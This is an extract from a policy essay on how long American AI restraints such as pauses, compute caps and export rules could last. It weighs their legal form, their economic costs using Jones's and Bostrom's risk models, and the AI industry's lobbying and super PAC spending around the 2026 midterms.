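| State law | The state's legislature and governor; Congress, by overriding it; a court | California's SB 53 | In force |
| Federal statute | Both houses, in practice with 60 senators, and the president; or two-thirds of each house without the president | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | In force |

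Pledges are the easiest to undo because they can end without anyone having to announce a decision. Their one advantage is that a new president can't revoke them. A company that finds its audits useful might continue them under any administration, but the pledge adds little to its reasons for doing so.

The agency rule in the table was abandoned faster than most would be. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. In May, two days before companies had to comply, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it in the meantime. Agencies can skip most of the usual procedure when they change export rules. An ordinary regulation often takes a year or more to remove, because the agency has to publish a proposal, answer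 comments and defend its reasons in court. That delay would probably keep a restraint in place through the first year of a hostile administration, but not through a full term.

State law is harder to rank. The president alone can do little about it, as the past year has shown, but a single act of Congress could override the laws of all fifty states at once, and a state legislature can repeal its own law with ordinary majorities. Only Congress can repeal a federal statute, and the Senate's 60-vote custom makes Congress slow to act.

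Even a statute can go unenforced. In 2024 Congress passed a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or have it banned in the United States, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. Trump told the Justice Department on his first day in office not to enforce it, and he kept extending that instruction through the year, although Congress had not repealed the law. A compute cap written into law would also depend on the executive branch for enforcement, so a president who opposed it could weaken it without a vote in Congress. The statute would still matter, because the next president could enforce it without new legislation.

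### How long orders, agencies and programs last

Political scientists have measured the survival of policies in general, but not of AI restraint. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, studied executive orders issued between 1937 and 2013 and found that an order is more likely to be revoked when the sitting president is ideologically far from the one who signed it. Biden's AI order is an extreme case. Most orders deal with routine administration that candidates don't mention, so an average survival rate for all orders would overstate the chances of survival for a restraint that one party campaigns against.

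Programs that Congress has funded are more durable, but elections affect them too. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell 2010) tracked federal domestic programs created between 1971 and 2003. Programs were more likely to die or lose money when the partisan makeup of Congress shifted away from that of the Congress that created them. Putting an AI rule in statute therefore makes it depend less on the presidency and more on Congress, which acts more slowly but whose partisan control also changes.

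Estimates of how long government organizations survive differ widely. Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, found that of 175 federal organizations that existed in 1923, 148 still existed in 1973. That is a loss of about 0.3% a year, far below the 2% a year that would give an eleven-year deal an 80% chance of surviving. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found that about 62% of the agencies the United States created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by 1997.

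The two results conflict less than they seem to. Kaufman started with organizations that were already established, so his method missed any that began after 1923 and died before 1973. Lewis included young agencies, and he attributes much of their mortality to political turnover. An agency set up in 2029 to police a pause would be young and would serve a cause the other party might oppose, so Lewis's figure is more relevant. Neither study measured whether surviving agencies were still doing their original jobs, so both would count CAISI as a survivor despite its new name.

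### Fragility and recovery

The federal record makes AI restraint look fragile. Biden's order lasted 15 months, his export rule four months and Trump's own controls on Anthropic 18 days. The previous section's worked example gave each election a 30% chance of ending a deal. One change of administration is too little evidence for a better estimate, but 30% is surely much too low when a restraint rests on an executive order that the winning candidate has promised to repeal.

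Restraint also recovered during this period. The president who revoked the reporting duty was holding back new models less than 17 months later, something Biden never did. His party and advisers were largely the same, and his June order still opens by condemning the previous administration's "bureaucratic constraints". His perception of the danger had changed because Mythos made it concrete. Type shifts can evidently lead toward restraint as well as away from it, and they can happen without an election.

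Legal form did little to bring this about. The shock came from a company's announcement, and the June order gave the lead to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It gave NIST, CAISI's parent, only a consulting role through the Commerce Department. The cybersecurity agency had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center. Old statutes did help, since Commerce could not have acted against Anthropic in June without the export control law. But presidents can choose whether to use such powers, so having them in law does little to ensure that the next president will use them.

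The record shows both a lapse and a recovery, and how reassuring the recovery is depends on what is being restrained. When a testing rule disappears for sixteen months and returns, the public has used some untested models in the meantime, but testers can still examine them late. Restoring a compute cap or a pause can't undo the gap in the same way, because companies keep the models they trained and what they learned from training them, and rivals abroad will have restarted too. Plan A requires an unbroken commitment, and the American experience gives almost no support for expecting one.

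This recovery came only after a visible scare, and the people who worry most about AI doubt that a scare will always come before the harm. It also produced a system that few people have a reason to defend. The Center for American Progress favors oversight of frontier models but wants this version replaced, because a president using secret criteria could approve a friend's model and hold back a critic's. A successor in 2029 could end the arrangement and claim to be restoring fairness.

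### Deadlines and bills before the new Congress

The accord had no deadlines until December. After a meeting with the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, the White House announced that each company had agreed to do three things by 31 December 2026: hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a first board committee meeting on compliance by then. A company could meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that the pledges remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

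Many groups want Congress to replace this with law. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked for mandatory, government-set safety standards and a federal minimum that leaves states free to go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that try to do something similar. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and give the government power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

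Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would put into law roughly what the administration has been doing informally. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the loosest of the bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both bills rely on independent verification organizations instead of government testers.

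The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside the companies and let CAISI, which had the word "safety" in its name until 2025, require them to keep within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to deal directly with the pace of development, so it is the only one of the three that resembles the restraint in Plan A.

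Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after passage, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. If Congress passed it in April 2027, the main provisions would begin in October 2028, weeks before a presidential election. A new president who opposed the act would inherit a regulator with no track record and few people whose jobs or businesses depended on it. The agencies Lewis studied were vulnerable at the same stage.

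Congress could also pass a weak law, which would be hard to strengthen for the same reasons that a strong one is hard to repeal. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today, and could prevent stronger rules later.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but they will be far short of the two-thirds of each house needed to override a veto, and they will need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate. Duball reported at the end of September that Trump still opposed federal legislation. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. Trump therefore seems likely to veto any strong bill, unless another shock changes his mind, as Mythos did, or the bill's supporters attach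 it to a defense or spending bill that he needs.

If the bill passed over a veto, it would have the support of 290 representatives and 67 senators and would be very hard to repeal. Until January 2029, Trump would still appoint the commerce secretary who enforced it.

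## Forgone economic gains and recessions

None of the AI rules that the United States adopted between 2023 and 2026 cost enough for ordinary voters to notice. A pause or a strict compute cap might, and its cost would depend mostly on whether people could keep using existing models.

### Training and use

Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, while a cluster of only a few can run the finished model for customers, which is called inference. The restraint he considers would ban training above a threshold but leave existing models in use. Under such a ban, an accounting firm would keep the AI it has and wait longer for a better one.

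Most of the gains of the next few years would probably survive such a freeze, because businesses are still learning to use the AI they have. Rubinton and Patro (2026), in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, put the share of American workers using generative AI at 37% in August 2025. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, cite surveys that found shallow use even at firms that report using AI, and note that productivity gains from similar technologies in the past lagged investment by years. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that AI frozen at today's level would still change the economy about as much as the internet did, over 20 years.

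Switching the models off would cost far more, and Barnett describes two ways governments could end up doing it. First, if they don't trust the devices that tell training from ordinary use, they may have to cut power to the chips and let each other's inspectors confirm it. Second, someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Nobody can prove to a rival that every copy is gone, so governments would have to watch even small clusters that could run it. A freeze is much cheaper if governments adopt it before anyone trains such a model.

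A compute cap alone would cost less than a freeze. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) expects AI to keep improving under a cap through better training data and more efficient methods, which would preserve some economic gains but weaken the cap. By the estimates Barnett collects, the computing power needed for a given ability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. To hold AI back for more than a few months, governments would therefore also have to restrict some research, giving up some of those gains.

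### AI in the growth figures

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, credits consumer spending and an AI boom that raised investment in information processing equipment by 37.4%. But GDP excludes imports, and the United States buys much of its AI hardware abroad.

AI spending has added substantially to US growth, though imports have offset most of the gain in some quarters. Federal Reserve economists estimate that it added 0.73 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026, when the economy grew at 2.1%, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). In the last quarter of 2025, the contribution was about 0.75 points before imports and 0.14 after. In the third quarter of 2026, imports again roughly canceled out the contribution, according to revised data in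 Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). The consultancy Oxford Economics put the contribution for all of 2025 at 0.4 points and expected about the same for 2026.

So far, AI's boost to the economy has come from building data centers and writing software. Soto and colleagues found that productivity trends have changed little, even in the industries most exposed to AI.

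Building AI infrastructure takes a large and growing share of output. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein 2026) calculates that spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data center shells reached 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter, up from an average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh 2026) estimates that completing the projected data centers would take about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, more than building the railroads or the highways took.

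If a freeze on training pushed Klein's figure back to its old average, investment would fall by 1.2% of GDP. Imports absorbed about 40% of AI spending's boost to growth in early 2026 and about 80% in late 2025, so the direct loss of output would be between 0.2% and 0.7% of GDP. That would be painful but probably too small to cause a recession alone. The drop might well be smaller, since companies would still need chips to serve customers. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, also argues that AI is pulling construction workers away from other building, and some of them would go back to it.

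Falling share prices could do more damage. Baker thinks stock gains are driving consumer spending, which leaves the economy vulnerable to a collapse in AI shares. Econbrowser's *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) estimates that GDP growth would be about two-thirds of a percentage point lower if household wealth stayed flat in 2026 after inflation, and that a 7% fall in the S&P 500 between June and December would have been enough to keep wealth flat. A believable announcement of a ten-year pause could easily cause a larger fall, because AI companies' valuations depend partly on models that investors expect them to sell years from now. About six in ten American households own shares, mostly in retirement accounts, although the richest tenth own close to nine-tenths of the total.

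The timing of that loss makes a pause harder to sustain. Prices would fall when the government announced the pause, so the president who adopted it would take the blame, while a successor who ended it would probably get a rally.

### A five-year freeze

Slower growth would be much harder for voters to see. If new models would have added 0.5 percentage points to growth every year, a freeze would leave output 0.5% lower than otherwise after one year, 1% lower after two, and 2.5% lower after five. The losses over the five years add up to 0.5 + 1 + 1.5 + 2 + 2.5 = 7.5% of one year's output. In an economy of roughly $32 trillion, that is $2.4 trillion, or about $18,000 per household.

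Published estimates of AI's effect on productivity growth vary widely. The Canadian bank BMO compares two of them. The Congressional Budget Office assumes that generative AI adds about 0.1 percentage points a year, while researchers at Anthropic, which BMO notes sells AI, estimated 1.8 points in November 2025 and lowered this to between 1.0 and 1.2 in early 2026. The last row of the table is based on much faster growth, 10% a year instead of the usual 2%.

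| Growth that new models would have added | Output after a five-year freeze | Total cost, as a share of one year's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points a year (Congressional Budget Office) | 0.5% lower | 1.5% |
| 0.5 points a year | 2.5% lower | 7.5% |
| 1.8 points a year (Anthropic, 2025) | 9% lower | 27% |
| 8 points a year (growth of 10% instead of 2%) | 31% lower | about 140% |

The 1.8 row is almost certainly too high for a freeze on training. Anthropic was estimating the potential gain as more businesses adopted the models of late 2025, and a freeze would leave most of that gain in place. The figure is closer to the loss from switching existing models off. All four rows are too low in another respect, because they cover only five years and output would stay below its old path until the economy caught up.

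Voters compare their income with last year's and can't see how the economy would have grown without the freeze, so growth of 2% instead of 2.5% is unlikely to bring down a government. That changes if a rival country is visibly growing faster, so a freeze that both the United States and China observe should be easier to sustain on economic grounds than one that only the United States observes.

### How much risk the gains are worth

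The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, worked out how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in exchange for growth. In his simpler model, running advanced AI raises consumption by *g* a year and carries a chance *δ* of extinction each year. Another year of it is worthwhile as long as

***δ* × *v* ≤ *g***

where *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones sets *v* at 6 for the United States today, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 by common estimates and average consumption is about $40,000. He takes *g* to be 10%. If the risk is 1% a year, the left side is 6% and society should carry on. If the risk is 2%, the left side is 12% and society should stop at once.

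As people get richer, *v* rises, because extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more. How fast it rises depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value. The middle columns below assume a 1% annual risk. The two right-hand columns come from a second model, in which society faces the whole risk once, when it adopts AI.

| *γ* | How long to run AI | Consumption multiplies by | Total chance of extinction | Highest one-time risk worth taking for 10% growth | The same, if AI also halves death rates |
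|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 in the two right-hand columns) | 40 years | 55 | 33% | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 | 4% | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 | 2% | 1.9% | 26.5% |

With *γ* at 2, even infinite consumption would justify a one-time risk of only about 7%, because there is a limit to how much better off money can make anyone. The model puts no such limit on the benefit of longer lives, which is why the last column is so different.

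Under Jones's rule, if new models would add 0.5 points of growth a year, the five-year freeze is worthwhile when they carry more than a 0.08% annual chance of extinction (0.5 ÷ 6), or about 1 in 1,200. At 1.8 points, the threshold is 0.3%. Many people who work on AI would put the danger of unrestrained development well above either figure. At 10% growth, the threshold is 1.7%, and the case for restraint depends much more on one's estimate of the risk.

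The rule probably overstates the economic loss from restraint, because it treats growth that a freeze would only postpone as lost for good. It also leaves out what researchers might do with the time, as Jones acknowledges. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) added safety progress during a pause to the model. An August 2025 correction fixed an error in the code, and in the new version pausing is the best choice in some cases.

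In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers the lives of people now alive instead of income. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. If the average person has 40 years left without it and 1,400 with it, launching at once raises life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit drops to 33%.

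He then allows for waiting. Let *p* be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone if launched today, *r* the rate at which safety work reduces that chance, *m₀* the present death rate (1 in 40 a year) and *m₁* the death rate afterward (1 in 1,400). The best delay is

***t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m₀* + *r*) / (*m₀* − *m₁*)]**

and if the result is negative, the best delay is zero. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show how much depends on the inputs. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best delay is eight months for a starting risk of 20% and 9.4 years for a starting risk of 50%. If it halves the risk every year, the 50% case needs only 3.9 years. Valuing future years 3% less for each year of waiting stretches the delays under the slower progress to 2.6 and 11.3 years.

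The formula in Bostrom's paper supports something like Plan A for anyone who shares the odds behind Plan A, although the paper is known as a case for speed and the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström called its position "abhorrent". Lifland's estimates for the race and for Plan A imply that the risk of a takeover starts at 75% and falls by about 9% a year. If a takeover killed everyone, the best delay would be nearly 14 years. If only half of takeovers did, the best delay would be about six and a half years. The disagreement over how long to wait is therefore mostly about the starting risk. Bostrom also leaves out future generations, and counting them would generally favor waiting longer.

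Bostrom's own advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible, then pausing for months or a few years. He reasons that researchers learn fastest once they have the actual system to study. Such a pause might not span even one presidential election. But it would come when AI could bring the greatest benefits, so each month would forgo more of them than a month of an early freeze. He lists recession among the ways a pause could go wrong, since it could leave people gloomier and more inclined to fight over existing resources.

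### Recessions and public support

Economists' and philosophers' models both assume a single planner who never faces an election. Voters in a recession are likely to care more about jobs than about a risk they can't see. No government has yet kept a costly AI rule through a downturn, so the closest evidence comes from climate change and the 2008 financial crisis.

In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Americans who saw solid evidence that the earth was warming fell from 71% in April 2008 to 57% in October 2009. Unemployment doubled over the same months, from 5% to 10%. If unemployment caused the whole fall, each extra point lowered that share by nearly three points. This is an upper bound, since other things changed too.

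*Business Cycle Effects on Concern about Climate Change* (Kahn and Kotchen, 2011) found that when a state's unemployment rose, its residents searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment". In national surveys, they became less likely to think warming was happening or to support action against it. In California, people in counties with rising unemployment were less likely to name the environment as the most important issue. *Declining Public Concern about Climate Change* (Scruggs and Benegal, 2012) used more than thirty years of American polls, along with European data. It concluded that economic insecurity explained the timing of the drop in concern better than media coverage, weather or party politics, and predicted that concern would recover with the job market. By October 2012, when unemployment had come down to about 8%, the share of Americans telling Pew there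 was solid evidence of warming was back at 67%.

Mildenberger and Leiserowitz (2017), in *Public Opinion on Climate Change*, attribute the decline in belief to cues from politicians rather than the recession, at a time when Republican leaders were turning against climate legislation. They used surveys that questioned the same Americans in 2008 and 2011, and found little sign that people whose economic circumstances had worsened were the ones who changed their minds. Pew's numbers are mixed evidence for this explanation. Belief fell by 14 points among Republicans and only 8 among Democrats, which fits it, but belief fell by 22 points among independents, who have no party leaders to follow.

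Following the same people over time is the better way to find out who changed their mind, but it could miss a shift in the national mood, because a frightening recession might worry people who kept their jobs as much as those who lost them. The studies also measure belief and concern, and governments can keep a policy when either dips. Australia repealed its carbon tax in 2014 without a recession, after a party had campaigned against it. The safest reading is that a recession lowers support by between zero and about ten points, and does more damage when a party is ready to blame the policy.

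### A downturn that starts with AI

Limits on AI could look like protection for jobs, whereas climate policy looked like a threat to them. If companies were replacing workers with AI during a recession, the unemployed might want more restraint, so the risk that restraint seemed to avoid would rise along with the economic gain given up. There is little sign of this yet. Soto and colleagues found that effects on jobs remain concentrated in a few groups, and Oxford Economics judged that AI was playing a small part in layoffs. Electricians and builders would see restraint differently, since a freeze could cancel the data centers they were working on.

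The effect of a collapse in AI investment would depend on whether it came before or after a compute cap. If the collapse came first, investors would already have written down the gains they would lose under a cap, and companies would have less money for lobbying, so a cap might never be easier to adopt. If the cap came first, people who lost money would blame it, and lifting it would look like a stimulus that costs the treasury nothing.

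Debt makes the second case worse. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet will exceed $800 billion in 2026, up from about $97 billion in 2020, and for the first time will be more than the cash their operations bring in. The companies are filling the gap with leases, joint ventures and private loans that make it hard to see who would bear any losses. If losses reached pension funds and insurers, a government might feel it had to rescue the industry, and the easiest first step would be to let companies resume training.

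An ordinary recession, one caused by energy prices or a war, for example, may be the most dangerous kind for restraint, because AI would then be one of the few parts of the economy still growing. Housing investment has already fallen in six of the last seven quarters, according to Wiseman.

### The European Union's delay

The European Union diluted its AI law without a recession. The AI Act took effect in August 2024 and phased in its duties over several years. Some of its heaviest rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Makers of these systems have to manage risks, keep records and make sure a person can oversee the system. The deadline was 2 August 2026, or 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

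Pressure over competitiveness began almost at once. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a report for the European Commission that Europe was falling behind the United States, partly because of its technology rules. In July 2025, while dozens of large European companies were asking for a two-year delay, a Commission spokesman said there would be no pause. In November the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. It explained, correctly, that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready.

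The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main deadline for the high-risk duties. It postponed that deadline by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the one for regulated products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act is still law, and the amendment also added a ban on apps that make fake nude images, but the postponed duties had never restrained frontier AI.

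If the gain forgone to paperwork on hiring software was enough to cause this delay, a European compute cap would face far stronger pressure. Companies that had spent money to comply on time also did worse than those that waited, so more will presumably wait before December 2027. As in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, the more companies expect a delay, the harder it is for the government to refuse one.

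### Designs that cost less

Leaving existing models in use is the most valuable concession governments can make when they restrain AI, provided they trust the monitoring this requires. Kokotajlo has suggested a milder domestic version, in which companies must devote, for instance, 80% of their computing power to customers and at most 20% to research. The companies would keep their income, and investors would have less reason to panic.

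Medicine deserves its own exemption from AI restraint. In Jones's model, the prospect of halving death rates raises the one-time risk worth taking from 4.9% to 29% when *γ* is 2, so a restraint that blocked cures would give its opponents their best argument. Conversely, Bostrom writes that if doctors could soon slow aging by 90% without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence. Barnett's regime would allow training on small amounts of computing power or in narrow, safe domains, which could cover much medical research. Governments would have to define the exemption narrowly at the start, since companies would have a strong incentive to call a general model a medical one.

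Plan A goes further and is designed to make restraint feel like a boom. In the scenario, GDP grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and governments hold growth to one doubling a year by capping total computing power and letting companies trade permits for it. The proceeds pay for a citizens' dividend, which most people need because only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. Monitoring is cheap, at 0.1 to 1% of the cost of each new data center. Voters getting richer that quickly would have little reason to resent the cap, and anyone proposing to abolish it would have to explain what would replace the dividend.

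These numbers are a scenario's assumptions, and no large economy has ever grown at anything like that rate. An opponent could also promise a bigger check by loosening the cap. The weakest point is probably the start, in 2029, when all new training stops, share prices fall, and the growth meant to pay for the dividend is still three years away. If a recession came in those years, the government would have to borrow to fund the dividend or ask voters to wait.

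## Lobbying and campaign money

Companies under a freeze on AI training would know how much money it cost them and would employ lobbyists to get it lifted, while few voters could say what it cost them.

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why this difference matters. Everyone in a group benefits from what the group wins, including those who did nothing to help, so each member is tempted to leave the work to others. In a large group, one person's effort makes no noticeable difference, so most people do nothing. In a small group, a single member's share of the winnings may be large enough to pay for the whole campaign.

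Suppose a rule on AI is worth $20 billion a year to 340 million Americans and costs five companies a combined $10 billion a year. The public gains twice as much as the companies lose, but each American gains only about $59, which hardly anyone would give up a weekend to defend. Each company loses $2 billion, so if $20 million of lobbying raised the chance of repeal by one percentage point, a company would break even on one year's savings alone.

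The imbalance does less harm when a government adopts a rule than in later years, because such rules often follow a scare, as Trump's June order followed Mythos, and voters and reporters pay attention for a few months. Three years later, the reporters have moved on and the danger looks smaller, perhaps because the rule is working, but the companies' lawyers are still reading every proposed exemption. Congress closed dozens of tax breaks in the Tax Reform Act of 1986, then made nearly 15,000 changes to the tax code over the next two decades, many of which opened new breaks.

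Lobbyists find settled policy hard to change. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) followed 98 issues in Washington and found little link between a side's resources and its success. On about six in ten of those issues, policy had not changed after four years. The same inertia would help protect an AI restraint that had become law, though probably more against repeal than against weakening, since an agency can often extend a deadline or widen an exemption without a vote in Congress.

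### The money before the 2026 midterms

AI developers spent little on lobbying at first. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic reported $280,000 and $720,000 for the same years. Meta reported about $24 million in 2024, though much of that had nothing to do with AI.

Election donations soon far exceeded these sums. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors donated more than $180 million before the midterms. The money went to nonprofits and to super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

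Leading the Future, the main industry super PAC, started in August 2025. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another large donor. The PAC wants one federal law to replace state AI rules. It also set out to punish lawmakers who push for such rules, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). Its model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections.

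In April, Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Federal filings showed that by mid-October the network's PACs had spent only $28.4 million and held a little over $20 million, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Most of the announced total was therefore presumably pledges or money for affiliates that disclose less. Brockman had pulled a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI's staff.

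Public First, a rival network, launched a few months later to support stricter rules. By the end of June, its nonprofit arm said it had raised over $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). A quarter of that came from Anthropic, whose total later reached $40 million. Anthropic required that its money not be used for elections. The nonprofit doesn't have to name its donors, while Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* notes that Leading the Future's super PAC discloses all of its donors.

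### Races and results

AI-focused super PACs had reported $72.3 million of election spending by 6 November, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). Groups that favor stricter rules spent $44.4 million of that, and industry groups spent $27.9 million.

Money for stricter AI rules, like money against them, came mostly from small groups, including Anthropic, employees of AI companies and teachers' unions. This is consistent with Mancur Olson's argument that small groups organize more easily than large ones. Defending AI restraint would also depend on a few donors, some of whom work for companies that a pause would stop from training new models.

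The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) reports that the two main networks spent $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act. That was 42% of their primary spending. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million opposing him, and he lost. His supporters seem to have spent more, so money alone doesn't explain the result. The winner, Micah Lasher, has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

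The industry grew cautious after the primaries. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In November, Leading the Future's network spent the most on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. It spent $3.2 million on her according to federal filings, or $4.8 million according to press reports. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

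| Group | What it wants | Results in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | One light federal law in place of state rules | Lost all three competitive races it chose; won safe seats and one Florida district |
| Public First | Binding rules for frontier developers, backed by both parties | Four of its Democrats won; four of its five Republicans lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Democrats who stand up to the AI industry | All six candidates it opposed lost |
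| Guardrails Alliance | To make AI industry money a liability for candidates | All five candidates it opposed lost |

These results are weak evidence about the effect of AI money, because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and Gage warns that the effects of the spending and the wave are hard to separate. Public First's network made a similar case for candidates of both parties, but only the Democrats did well, which fits the wave better than any effect of its ads. In July, the network had announced a $15 million project to win over conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). AI restraint needs Republican support if it has to outlast a change of party.

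High win rates also mean little. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries, according to CNBC. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn't* (White, 2026) explains that Fairshake gets such numbers by giving small sums to candidates who were going to win anyway. In 2026 its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favorites and 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future even spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

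### What the spending can be shown to have changed

The filings are good evidence of who paid for advertising, but not of what it achieved. Koltai (2026) found in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* that Leading the Future's affiliates praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior" and a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA". Neither line is about AI, so neither candidate's result would show what voters think of AI rules.

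Some spending does not appear in election filings. A nonprofit called Innovation Council Action promised a $100 million campaign for AI, but Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no record of it spending on federal elections. The group could still have paid for other kinds of advocacy, which it has to report only once a year, to the tax authorities. *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that the Campaign Legal Center has filed a complaint accusing two of Leading the Future's affiliates of sending over 90% of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies.

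Filings also can't show which bills legislators were too nervous to write. White argues that much of crypto's power in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of its PACs, and that its losses in 2026 have reduced that fear. The same is probably true of Leading the Future for now.

Private access may have mattered more than any of this. David Sacks's objections may have helped shorten the review period in Trump's June order, though Trump also disliked the longer version. The shorter period is a bigger change in federal policy than any that anyone can trace to the super PACs.

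### Companies that ask for limits

AI companies don't lobby as a bloc, and their leaders sometimes change position. Brockman helped found Leading the Future, but on 30 November 2026 he and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

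They suggested basing the limit on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words. Better models score lower, so the limit would be a minimum score.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's scores and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected such a limit to push developers toward reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. If Kaplan is right, a model could become much better at hacking while staying within the limit, and the agreement would weaken every year even if its text stayed the same.

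A private agreement among competitors to hold back their products might also break antitrust law, which gives companies that want limits a reason to ask the government for them. Anthropic did ask, circulating a confidential bill in Congress that Politico published on 16 October. The bill disappointed the company's allies, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already there, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). It would not require outside evaluators to have a license. To block a model, the government would have to persuade a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which is much harder than sending a letter, as Commerce had done to Anthropic in June.

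The draft would also have overridden some state laws, the part of American AI regulation that Trump had been unable to cancel. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. A company can pay for a campaign for stricter rules and also draft a bill that would make those rules easier to escape.

### When a company wants a rule to last

A regulated company gains from a rule if holding back its rivals is worth more to it than the rule costs. Some developers would test a new model for three months even without a rule, out of caution or fear of lawsuits, but a rival that skips the tests can then take their customers. Requiring everyone to test costs the careful developers almost nothing and protects their sales.

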